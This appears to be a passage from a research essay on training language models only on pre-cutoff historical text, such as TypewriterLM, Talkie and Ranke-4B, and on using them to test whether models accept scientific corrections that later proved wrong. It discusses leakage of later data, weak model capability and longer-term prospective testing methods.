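Several teams have trained models only on old text, mostly for historical research. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model in *Introducing talkie*. A team in Zurich made Ranke-4B, a family of five models, and daily.dev lists their cutoff dates.

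| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 |

These dates suit some of the cases well. Researchers could test TypewriterLM on the question about scurvy, the 1939 version of Ranke-4B on the one about the Soviet famine, and Talkie on the rejection of continental drift, which measurements of the sea floor later overturned. According to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026), Talkie has an open licence, so anyone could run that test.

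For recent cases, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, a series with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its makers wanted to test financial forecasts using models that had not been trained on later data. Researchers could use the versions up to 2014 for the question about the hot hand, but later versions might have been trained on reports of the bias, which was in the news by 2015. None of these models has a cutoff in the late 1980s, when the mistaken correction about trans fat still stood.

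The test fails if the model's training data contains the answer, and collections of old texts sometimes include later material. Talkie, for example, has learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president, along with some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material can get in through modern introductions to old books or wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from journals that began before 1913. The catalogue had given later volumes the date of the first volume.

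Luo and colleagues tested these and several smaller models on 1,744 historical events. No model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even by the more lenient of their two standards. But that figure covers famous events, and a single later textbook that leaked into the training data could spoil a question about scurvy without changing the figure. The test will also detect few leaks in a model that recalls little of its training data. Before testing TypewriterLM on lemon juice, a researcher should test it on ascorbic acid, the name that chemists later gave to vitamin C.

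Another check uses the same loss as in training to measure how poorly a model predicts descriptions of later events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, finds that a rise in loss after 1840 doesn't prove that a cutoff holds, because loss also rose after that date in models of older text whose training collections didn't stop there.

The more serious problem is that the models aren't very capable. On easy school science questions, most of which offer four choices, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. On a harder set they scored 28% and 36%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A model at that level probably can't weigh a hospital's records against an experiment on guinea pigs, so if it accepted every correction we would learn almost nothing about deference.

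Part of the difficulty is that computers misread old print. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They planned to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could eventually collect enough old text to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

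Teaching such a model to answer questions can also expose it to modern opinions. Talkie's conversational version recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff by the strict standard, compared with 2.9% for its base model. But the developers used versions of Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which may have passed on modern opinions. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this risk by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in old documents, but its best version recalled only 6.2%.

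### What researchers have tried so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of date-limited models on corrections that later proved wrong. Levine and colleagues propose a related test of whether a model can arrive at discoveries made after its cutoff, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. That would test invention, but a model that can't invent anything could still detect that a published correction conflicts with published evidence.

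Historians mostly want a model to reproduce the beliefs of a period rather than track the truth. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* lists reconstructing those beliefs as one aim of such models, so a model that repeated what doctors said about scurvy in 1913 would be a success. Talkie seems to do this to some extent. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe a 2026 with steamships and penny novels.

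Researchers have also tried to make modern models respond as if they were from an earlier time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model it knows nothing after a certain date. Such a prompt is much weaker than a real training cutoff, because information about the reversal is still in the model's parameters and may influence its answer. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that prompting a modern model with old prose didn't make it write in the style of the period. After further training on old text, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period text from the start.

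The statements from Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiment are a useful starting point. For Darwin, they separated claims that people believed in 1882 from claims already recognised as false, including debunked misconceptions. They told the model generating the false statements to leave out anything ambiguous or debatable, which made sense for calibrating a truth probe. But mistaken corrections are most likely to be among the debatable claims.

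The best models of 2026 are far more capable than any date-limited model, and researchers could test them on corrections that nobody has overturned yet. Using corrections reversed since a model's stated cutoff is risky, because the stated date may be wrong or missing. For example, *LLMLagBench* reports that Amazon gave no cutoff for Nova Pro. When asked, the model gave October 2023 as its cutoff, but the benchmark found signs of text from as late as May 2024.

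A safer method is to record a model's answers about current corrections, without letting it search the internet, and wait for new measurements. The model can't have seen those measurements, because they don't exist yet. This takes years and requires a very long list of corrections. If 5% of corrections are wrong and new evidence exposes 40% of those within ten years, a researcher would need to start with 5,000 corrections to find 100 wrong ones in that time.
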